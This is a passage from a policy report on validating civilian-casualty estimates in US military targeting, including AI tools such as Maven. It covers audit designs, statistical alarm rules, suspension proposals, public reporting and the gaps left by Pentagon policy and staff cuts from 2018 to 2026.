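The review offers little support for that. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that an aircraft had fired the warning shots about 15 metres in front of the moving van, which at 15 miles per hour gave the driver two or three seconds to react. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst had recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it. The command told NPR for *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed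 civilians* (2024) that a second review was nearly finished, but its results have never come out.

If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, which would count as a success in an accuracy test. The disputed step was the judgement that the van was hostile, which people seem to have made within moments. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" therefore goes further than the evidence. But a correct detection can put civilians in danger if it draws attention to them and nobody has time to find out who they are. The log would need to record what label the operator saw and who first called the van a threat.

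### Auditing while the war goes on

A command can test a new model on live cases by running it in parallel with the existing process and hiding its answers from everyone involved in the strikes. The cases where the two disagree are the most informative. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes, the new model alone warns of civilian harm in 40, and the existing process alone does in 20. Investigators find harm in 10 of the 40 and 1 of the 20. Switching to the new model would gain ten correct warnings and lose one, but it would also replace 19 false alarms with 30. Investigators should also examine a random sample of the other 940 strikes, because both methods could be wrong about the same strike.

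Hiding a new model's estimates from the people approving a strike is hard to defend when it estimates that 50 people are inside the building. The command could show only extreme warnings to a safety officer, who could ask staff to review the target again. Those warnings could influence decisions, so auditors would have to analyse the affected cases separately. The officer should never pass on reassurance from the model, because nobody yet knows whether the model is reliable.

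Parallel running tests the software. Auditors can test the estimates that people actually use by drawing a random sample of past cases and having a second analyst redo the estimates from the original evidence, without seeing the first estimate, the decision or the outcome.

The audit sample must include rejected targets. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, analysts confused one-casualty and six-casualty targets a fifth of the time. If equally good analysts independently re-estimated every target, their estimates would average 2.6 for the approved targets, which all had a first estimate of 1. An auditor who checked only those targets would conclude that the first analysts were biased towards low numbers. But the new estimates for the rejected targets would average 4.4, against a first estimate of 6. The first analysts made errors in both directions, and the approved targets included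 only the underestimates because the rule approved targets with low estimates. Retraining the analysts to give higher numbers would not fix this, but a second opinion before approval would help.

Two analysts can also make the same mistake. Both would have called the Minab school a naval building if they had been given the same database entry. Some of the second estimates should therefore start from new imagery and public sources.

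Near misses give auditors more cases to learn from. A crew may abort a strike because a child walks into view, or a late check may reveal that a "barracks" is a clinic. A bomb may land on an empty street that was full an hour earlier. For each case, auditors should ask who or what prevented the harm, and whether anything else would have done so. Marguiles notes that large organisations in high-risk settings often discount small errors that can grow into larger ones, and cites a RAND finding that the US military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm.

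A rising count of near misses isn't necessarily bad news, because crews may have become more willing to report them. Crews will stop reporting if it leads to punishment, so the review has to be separate from discipline.

### An alarm rule

A command also needs to decide, before a campaign starts, how many harmful strikes are too many. Suppose the analysts' own forecasts add up to 2 harmful strikes per 100. If the forecasts are right and the strikes are independent, the Poisson formula for rare events gives the probability of 6 or more:

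P(6 or more) = 1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

That is about 1.7 percent, so six harmful strikes in 100 would be good reason to doubt the forecasts. The rule is much less reliable at catching moderate errors.

| True number of harmful strikes per 100 | Chance that the alarm goes off in a given 100 strikes |
|---|---|
| 2 (the forecast is right) | 1.7% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 55% |
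| 10 | 93% |

If the true rate is twice the forecast, the alarm will take about 465 strikes to go off on average, and by then about 19 strikes will have harmed civilians. Lowering the threshold from six to five would raise the chance of catching a doubled rate from 21 to 37 percent. But in a campaign of 13,500 strikes, like the one in Iran, a command with accurate forecasts could then expect about seven false alarms instead of two. Accepting seven would be reasonable if each one led only to a quick review.

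Missing outcome records can keep the alarm from going off. In the earlier example, where investigators recorded only a quarter of the harmful strikes, the alarm would go off no more often than if the forecasts were right. Full investigations can also take months, so the command needs faster warning signs, such as a jump in credible allegations or in disagreements between first and second estimates.

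Counting the strikes that exceed their stated upper limit also gives a strike on a school full of children the same weight as a strike that injures one bystander. One strike that causes far more harm than its upper limit should therefore trigger the alarm by itself.

### What an alarm should lead to

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes a mandatory suspension of an AI system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent review would then examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson compares this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed limit. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability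 or lawful use.

Commanders would probably object that a pause would slow operations. Moore told Bloomberg that the benefit of algorithms is speed, and in January 2026 Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, both quoted in The Independent. The objection has some merit. Troops under fire may need support in minutes, and a mobile launcher can fire again while staff wait for a review. If the software makes fewer mistakes than people working without it, suspending it could lead to more civilian deaths.

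Suspending the software may also leave the real fault in place. An article in Lawfare argues that the problem behind the Minab strike was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. If an old database label caused the error, staff working by hand from the same database could repeat it.

A narrower pause would address much of this. After a strike like Minab, the command could hold planned attacks on fixed sites until someone had checked each label against a recent image, while attacks on moving launchers continued. At 340 targets a day, perhaps 200 of them fixed, an extra half-hour per fixed target would take 100 hours of work a day, or nine people on 12-hour shifts, which is a small number for a force of this size. If reviewers then traced the error to one model version, the command could withdraw that version everywhere.

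The military's investigator of the El Burr strike recommended reminding every team that "accuracy is more important than speed". The Intercept found no sign that anyone acted on the recommendation. A pause is more likely to happen if a rule specifies in advance who starts it, how long it lasts and what evidence ends it. The commander whose strikes prompted the pause should not be the only person who can end it.

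### Publishing the results

Auditors with security clearances could read the full logs and publish totals: how many strikes they examined, how much harm the analysts forecast, how much investigators found, and how often the software and the analysts disagreed. Publishing these totals does not require disclosing coordinates, informants' names or sensor details. Castner, of Amnesty International, similarly said of Somalia in The Nation's *Death From Above* that the organisation wanted basic targeting policy, not sensitive intelligence.

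Some channels for publication already exist. Congress requires the Pentagon to report on civilian harm each year (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). U.S. Africa Command has published quarterly totals of harm reports received, closed and carried over, but those totals do not cover forecasts. According to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, though it has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year.

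Published totals can still reveal secret information if each group contains too few strikes. If a table listed one strike on a weapons laboratory in May, anyone who followed the news would know which strike it was. Auditors can merge small groups (for example, those with fewer than ten strikes), delay publication by several months, and check that nobody can work out the details of a single strike by subtracting one report's totals from the next.

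Auditors do not need to keep their method secret. After the Baghuz review, CIVIC complained that the public summary left out how investigators had worked and reached their conclusions. Auditors could publish their sampling plan, their definition of a civilian and their rules for weighing witness accounts before they open the first file.

Readers also need some assurance that the auditors saw the real records. The auditors should draw the sample themselves and publish how many files the command withheld. The command could also release a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log but does not reveal its contents. Months later, the auditors could recompute the code from the log they received and check that it matches the one released that day.

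## Who has the duty to validate: US policy from 2018 to 2026

US policy does not make anyone in particular responsible for ordering audits like these. The main law on civilian casualties and the Pentagon instruction that implements it assign several related duties, such as reviewing the estimation method and recording harm, but neither expressly requires anyone to compare the estimates with the outcomes. Since early 2025, the Pentagon has also lost or reassigned many of the staff who carried out the related duties.

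### The end of the casualty cutoff value

The Pentagon dropped the casualty cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that this was because it had not found such values "either effective or useful". Cutoffs began partly as a way to settle arguments. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traces them to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew was watching the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a Central Command lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Gersten says they were bodyguards. Several months later, the command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with an estimate of four and a limit of six could strike without a debate.

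The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, opposed the removal. He argued that aircrews and their commanders are too far from the people below them, that a numerical limit makes them think about those people, and that civilians fare better when the limit is low. The last claim is plausible but hard to confirm from the war against Islamic State, because commanders relaxed the limit just before the fighting reached the crowded districts of west Mosul, where casualties would probably have risen under any limit.

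Gersten's experience counts against cutoffs. As a deputy commander in that war in 2015 and 2016, he sometimes had to wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of about 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the referrals took time and changed no decisions. But that count excludes any strike that an officer thought did not justify a referral. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law requires and prolongs a war, giving groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

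Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting specialist, thought the cutoff served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates being compared with it. Woods wanted to keep the cutoff, but said he might have minded its removal less if the estimates had been calibrated and commanders had learned from their errors. Both men considered the estimates unreliable, which matters more for validation than their disagreement about the cutoff. That problem remains without the cutoff because approval authority still depends on expected casualties.

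### A law, a plan and an instruction

In 2018 Congress also required the Pentagon, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, to put one senior civilian in charge of policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon gave the job to the Deputy Under Secretary for Policy that October. According to the Department of War Inspector General, the policy has to provide for sharing lessons, identifying the causes of casualties, letting the public report harm, and keeping in regular contact with outside organisations. Identifying causes is the closest of these to validation, but an official could do it without looking at a forecast.

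The Pentagon took five years to publish the policy. Hunke, who manages the US program at CIVIC, notes that work on it began under the first Trump administration. Before it was finished, Defense Secretary Austin ordered a broader reform. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) set out 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. One was to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central office for research, training and advice to commands.

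The Department of Defense issued its policy, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), as instruction DoDI 3000.17 in December 2023, more than a year late. CIVIC (2024) found that the delay had stalled every action that depended on the policy. In July 2024 the Joint Chiefs added their own instruction, CJCSI 5840.01, to help commands apply it consistently.

Four of the duties in DoDI 3000.17 bear most directly on whether anyone could validate an estimate.

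| Duty | Who has it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review the estimation method | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with the Pentagon's weapons-effects group | A working group meets twice a year; no published comparison with outcomes |
| Record outcomes | Commands such as Central Command; the Army for a shared database | Assessments continue with fewer staff; the database project has ended |
| Map where civilians are | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | Specialist teams at commands; a civilian map layer for Maven |
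| Learn from incidents | The commands and the Center of Excellence | A classified study of the 2025 Yemen campaign; the Center has lost most of its staff |

### Reviewing the method

The first duty is the closest US policy comes to a duty to validate. Under DoDI 3000.17, the Chairman "leads efforts to periodically review and improve" the collateral damage methodology. The Department of Defense sets no interval or measure of accuracy for these reviews, and does not ask reviewers to use outcome records or publish their findings. Reviewers could therefore meet the requirement by updating the blast tables every few years.

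The reviewers would also be checking their own work, because the Chairman issues the method and the weapons-effects group (the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness) calculates its hazard radii. Their expertise is essential, but somebody else should choose the sample of strikes and do the scoring.

Some review of the method has taken place. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Activities of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2025) describes a Collateral Damage Working Group that the weapons-effects group convenes twice a year. Staff from the Center first attended in late fiscal year 2024, alongside experts from bodies such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They discussed two known omissions from the method, secondary explosions and civilians passing through the area, and how to alert commanders to those risks. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether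 the current method accounts for either.

### Outcome records without the estimates

DoDI 3000.17 lists the minimum data that a command must keep, to the extent practicable, on the operations it reviews for civilian harm. The list includes the date, place, type of operation, munition, target, units involved, assessed casualties and lessons learned, but not the casualty estimate made before the strike. Commands are allowed to record the estimate, and some may do so, but a command that kept only the minimum would have no forecasts to compare with outcomes. Adding the estimate to the list would be a small change and would probably help validation more than any other edit to the policy.

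If assessors cannot settle on a single casualty figure, they are supposed to give a lower and an upper bound, but they may report the upper bound alone. This would make AI estimates harder to evaluate. For example, if a strike killed between two and ten people and assessors reported only "10", an estimate of five would look much too low even though it is well within the range.

Commands may also assess many strikes together when resources are short. If ten strikes killed 12 people, nobody can tell from the total whether the deaths came from the strike estimated to kill ten or from one estimated to kill none.

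Joint assessments could become more common in a larger war. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) summarises a study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. After more than 25 expert interviews, a literature review and case studies, the researchers concluded that large-scale combat may require assessments of whole areas or periods instead of single incidents. This approach is realistic when forces strike hundreds of targets a day, but it would not produce the data needed for calibration. Investigating a random sample of strikes one by one, as proposed earlier, would still provide some of that data.

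The Army was supposed to build a database for all this information. Under the 2022 plan, command software would have fed it a digital record of each operation, sparing staff much of the work of finding old strike files. In fiscal year 2024 the Center advised the Army on ways to match reports of civilian harm with operational data. An evaluator would need the same matching to compare estimates with outcomes. The database was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but the Pentagon's components stopped funding it. The Department of War says the Center has since begun looking at existing platforms as a stopgap.

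### Mapping where civilians are

The Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security must set priorities for collecting information on where civilians live, their population density and their habits, "as such information changes during conflict". Peacetime population tables lack these updates. The policy also requires the Under Secretary to have processes for receiving and checking information from aid groups and other public sources.

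In its 2022 plan, the Department of Defense wanted Oak Ridge's population data and the locations of humanitarian organisations included in the official target database, the MIDB, and in its replacement. It asked for 15 posts at the Defense Intelligence Agency to support the wider reform. It also asked for two people at each of nine commands to start new Civilian Environment Teams. Each team would eventually have four members, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in local society, a civil engineer and an urban planner.

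Part of this happened. Central Command brought analysts from its team into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its earlier campaign against the Houthis. The Center developed a civilian map layer for Maven and sent a targeting specialist to army exercises to adapt it. That layer may be the source of some of the civilian information that CSIS saw in Maven's interface, although no public source connects them. The MIDB entry for the Minab school stayed wrong, whatever the agencies added to the database.

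The plan and the instruction also call for standard terms to describe how confident analysts are. If "probable" means 55 percent to one analyst and 90 percent to another, nobody can check whether "probable" identifications are right as often as they should be. If each term had a defined range of probabilities, evaluators could score positive identification in the same way as casualty forecasts.

### Learning from incidents

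The commands have to act on lessons from their own assessments and pass them to the Center, which looks for trends across the commands. During Operation Rough Rider, the Yemen campaign, the Center advised Central Command on how far to trust reports from local organisations. It also planned to send extra assessors, but the campaign ended first. In August 2025 the Center began a study of the campaign, based on interviews with staff from Central Command and Special Operations Command, and it circulated a classified report within two months. Interviews can reveal that an analyst lacked drone video or distrusted a source, but not how often estimates were wrong.

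The Center also expanded its training, giving its basic course to 212 people in fiscal year 2025, up from 111 the year before. In June 2025 it piloted a course for assessors who investigate civilian harm. Part of the course taught them to recognise misidentification and collateral effects as causes. These skills would make outcome records more reliable if the trained assessors stayed in the job.

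### What the Pentagon cut

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Department of War Inspector General. It had not fully completed any of them by the deadline that September.

The cuts were only part of the reason. Fifteen Pentagon components had also struggled to hire qualified people. The plan's steering committee met seven times in two years but did not name the offices primarily responsible for the actions until December 2024, after the plan's last year had begun. When an action was assigned to every command, each could easily leave it to the others.

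In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major changes to the program. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many components acted as if he had. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change.

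The Center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, a cut of more than three-quarters, though the Department of War calls it about two-thirds. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Center still had nine staff in July 2026 and that officials said they could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's work on harm assessments until he lost his job in the cuts, told Turse that the Pentagon kept the Center mainly so that it could say it was following the law. Bryant has reason to be angry, but the ban on investigating Minab, if the officials are right, supports his claim that the Center has little influence over operations.

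Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and other commands struggled too. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that when Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to handle such reports. Yet the 2018 law requires the Pentagon's policy to give the public a way to submit these reports.

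Validation is unlikely with so few people. If fully investigating one strike took one person two weeks, a random sample of 100 strikes would take that person 200 weeks, or almost four years. Ten people could finish in 20 weeks.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who believe the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm had it survived. They may be right about some strikes, but the program had not run long enough for anyone to measure its effect. A ProPublica summary of the article says the administration ended the program in 2025, but the inspector general reported more exactly that the Pentagon dismantled much of the program without formally cancelling it.

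### An assistant that is 97 percent faster

The Center also built a prototype AI assistant by adding its own library of guidance to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform. A company then helped connect it to Maven for Scarlet Dragon, an 18th Airborne Corps exercise. Civil affairs officers, who deal with the local population, used it to validate information about the civilian environment. The Department of War reports that it shortened their timeline by 97 percent.

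The Pentagon describes an AI tool for checking background information about civilians. The headlines on Turse's and Zhang's articles imply a broader role, in which AI now does the work of the dismissed staff, including assessing casualties. The Pentagon was interested in such tools before the cuts, since the Center had two contractors studying AI and other new technology in fiscal year 2024.

More seriously, the Pentagon has published the time saved but not an error rate. If the officers used to spend most of the 100 minutes comparing maps and calling aid groups, an assistant that skipped those steps would be faster but worse. A planted-error test, like the one described earlier for school labels, would show how many mistakes the assistant and the officers each let through. Three other Army corps have asked for improved versions to help with targeting, so the test should come before those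 versions are delivered.

### The Pentagon's position and the law

The Pentagon says it still meets its obligations. In its report on civilian casualties in 2025, the Department of War describes the military as "steadfastly committed to limiting harm to civilians" and says its forces routinely follow standards stricter than the law of war. It also says that every operation that year was consistent with the best practices in a 2016 executive order on civilian casualties. These claims are about how forces conduct operations, and the report does not say how accurate their estimates were.

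The inspector general warned in May 2026 that the Pentagon may not comply with DoDI 3000.17, a policy that federal law requires it to have. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands said that losing the money and staff also increased the risk to US personnel and missions. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law. The Under Secretary for Policy disagreed that one was necessary and said that reviews of the Center and the policy were under way.

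Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, to operate the Center and to report to Congress each year. DoDI 3000.17 remains in force, and the Pentagon cites it as the basis for its assessments. But a Defense Secretary can rewrite the instruction, and it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, so a family whose relatives died in a strike could not use it to demand that the Pentagon compare its estimate with the death toll. The 2022 plan has even less legal force, since it states that nothing in it implies a legal requirement.

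Congress could close the main gap by requiring an annual comparison of estimates with outcomes, naming the official responsible for it, and having someone outside the chain of command check the results.

### Rules for testing the software

DoDI 3000.17 contains no duties specific to AI. Commands have to issue guidance on positive identification and collateral damage estimation whether or not software helps with them, so commanders remain responsible for the strike. The instruction does not say who must test the software before it is used.

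The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires validation of only some of the AI used in targeting. Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing of weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It also covers weapons that point out or rank targets but leave the choice to an operator, such as a drone carrying that kind of software. Whether it covers Maven is more debatable, because Maven informs people who then choose among separate weapons. If an analyst types an AI estimate of the number of people present into a collateral damage worksheet, that estimate seems to fall outside the directive, although it could change who approves the strike.

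A change to 882E, the military's main safety standard, could serve as a model. Since fiscal year 2024, the Department of Defense has required safety tests of new weapon systems to cover civilians as well as friendly troops. Extending the standard to software that estimates casualties would give program managers a familiar procedure and a clear point at which to stop a faulty product.

### Allies and the 2022 declaration

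US allies have similar gaps. The British baseline study described earlier found no central register of harm, the kind of record that the Pentagon designed and then abandoned.

Dutch aircraft carried out the 2015 strike on Hawija, and in January 2025 an independent Dutch commission found that the country's forces had relied heavily on American information that they could not fully check. After the strike, the defence ministry held talks with Airwars and other groups about how to track and report civilian harm, but better reporting after a strike would not solve this problem. A country that flies missions using a partner's estimates needs access to the evidence behind those estimates, or at least the right to redo a sample of them.

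*Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, an article by a Red Cross lawyer, describes the American plan and instruction as a unilateral effort that civil society pushed hard for. The nearest international commitment is a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and some 80 other states endorsed in November 2022. They agreed to assess the damage from their attacks and learn from it as far as feasible, and to share data on the effects on civilians where appropriate. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require states to keep the estimates they made before their strikes, so a state could publish every casualty figure it has and still be unable to tell whether its forecasts were accurate.
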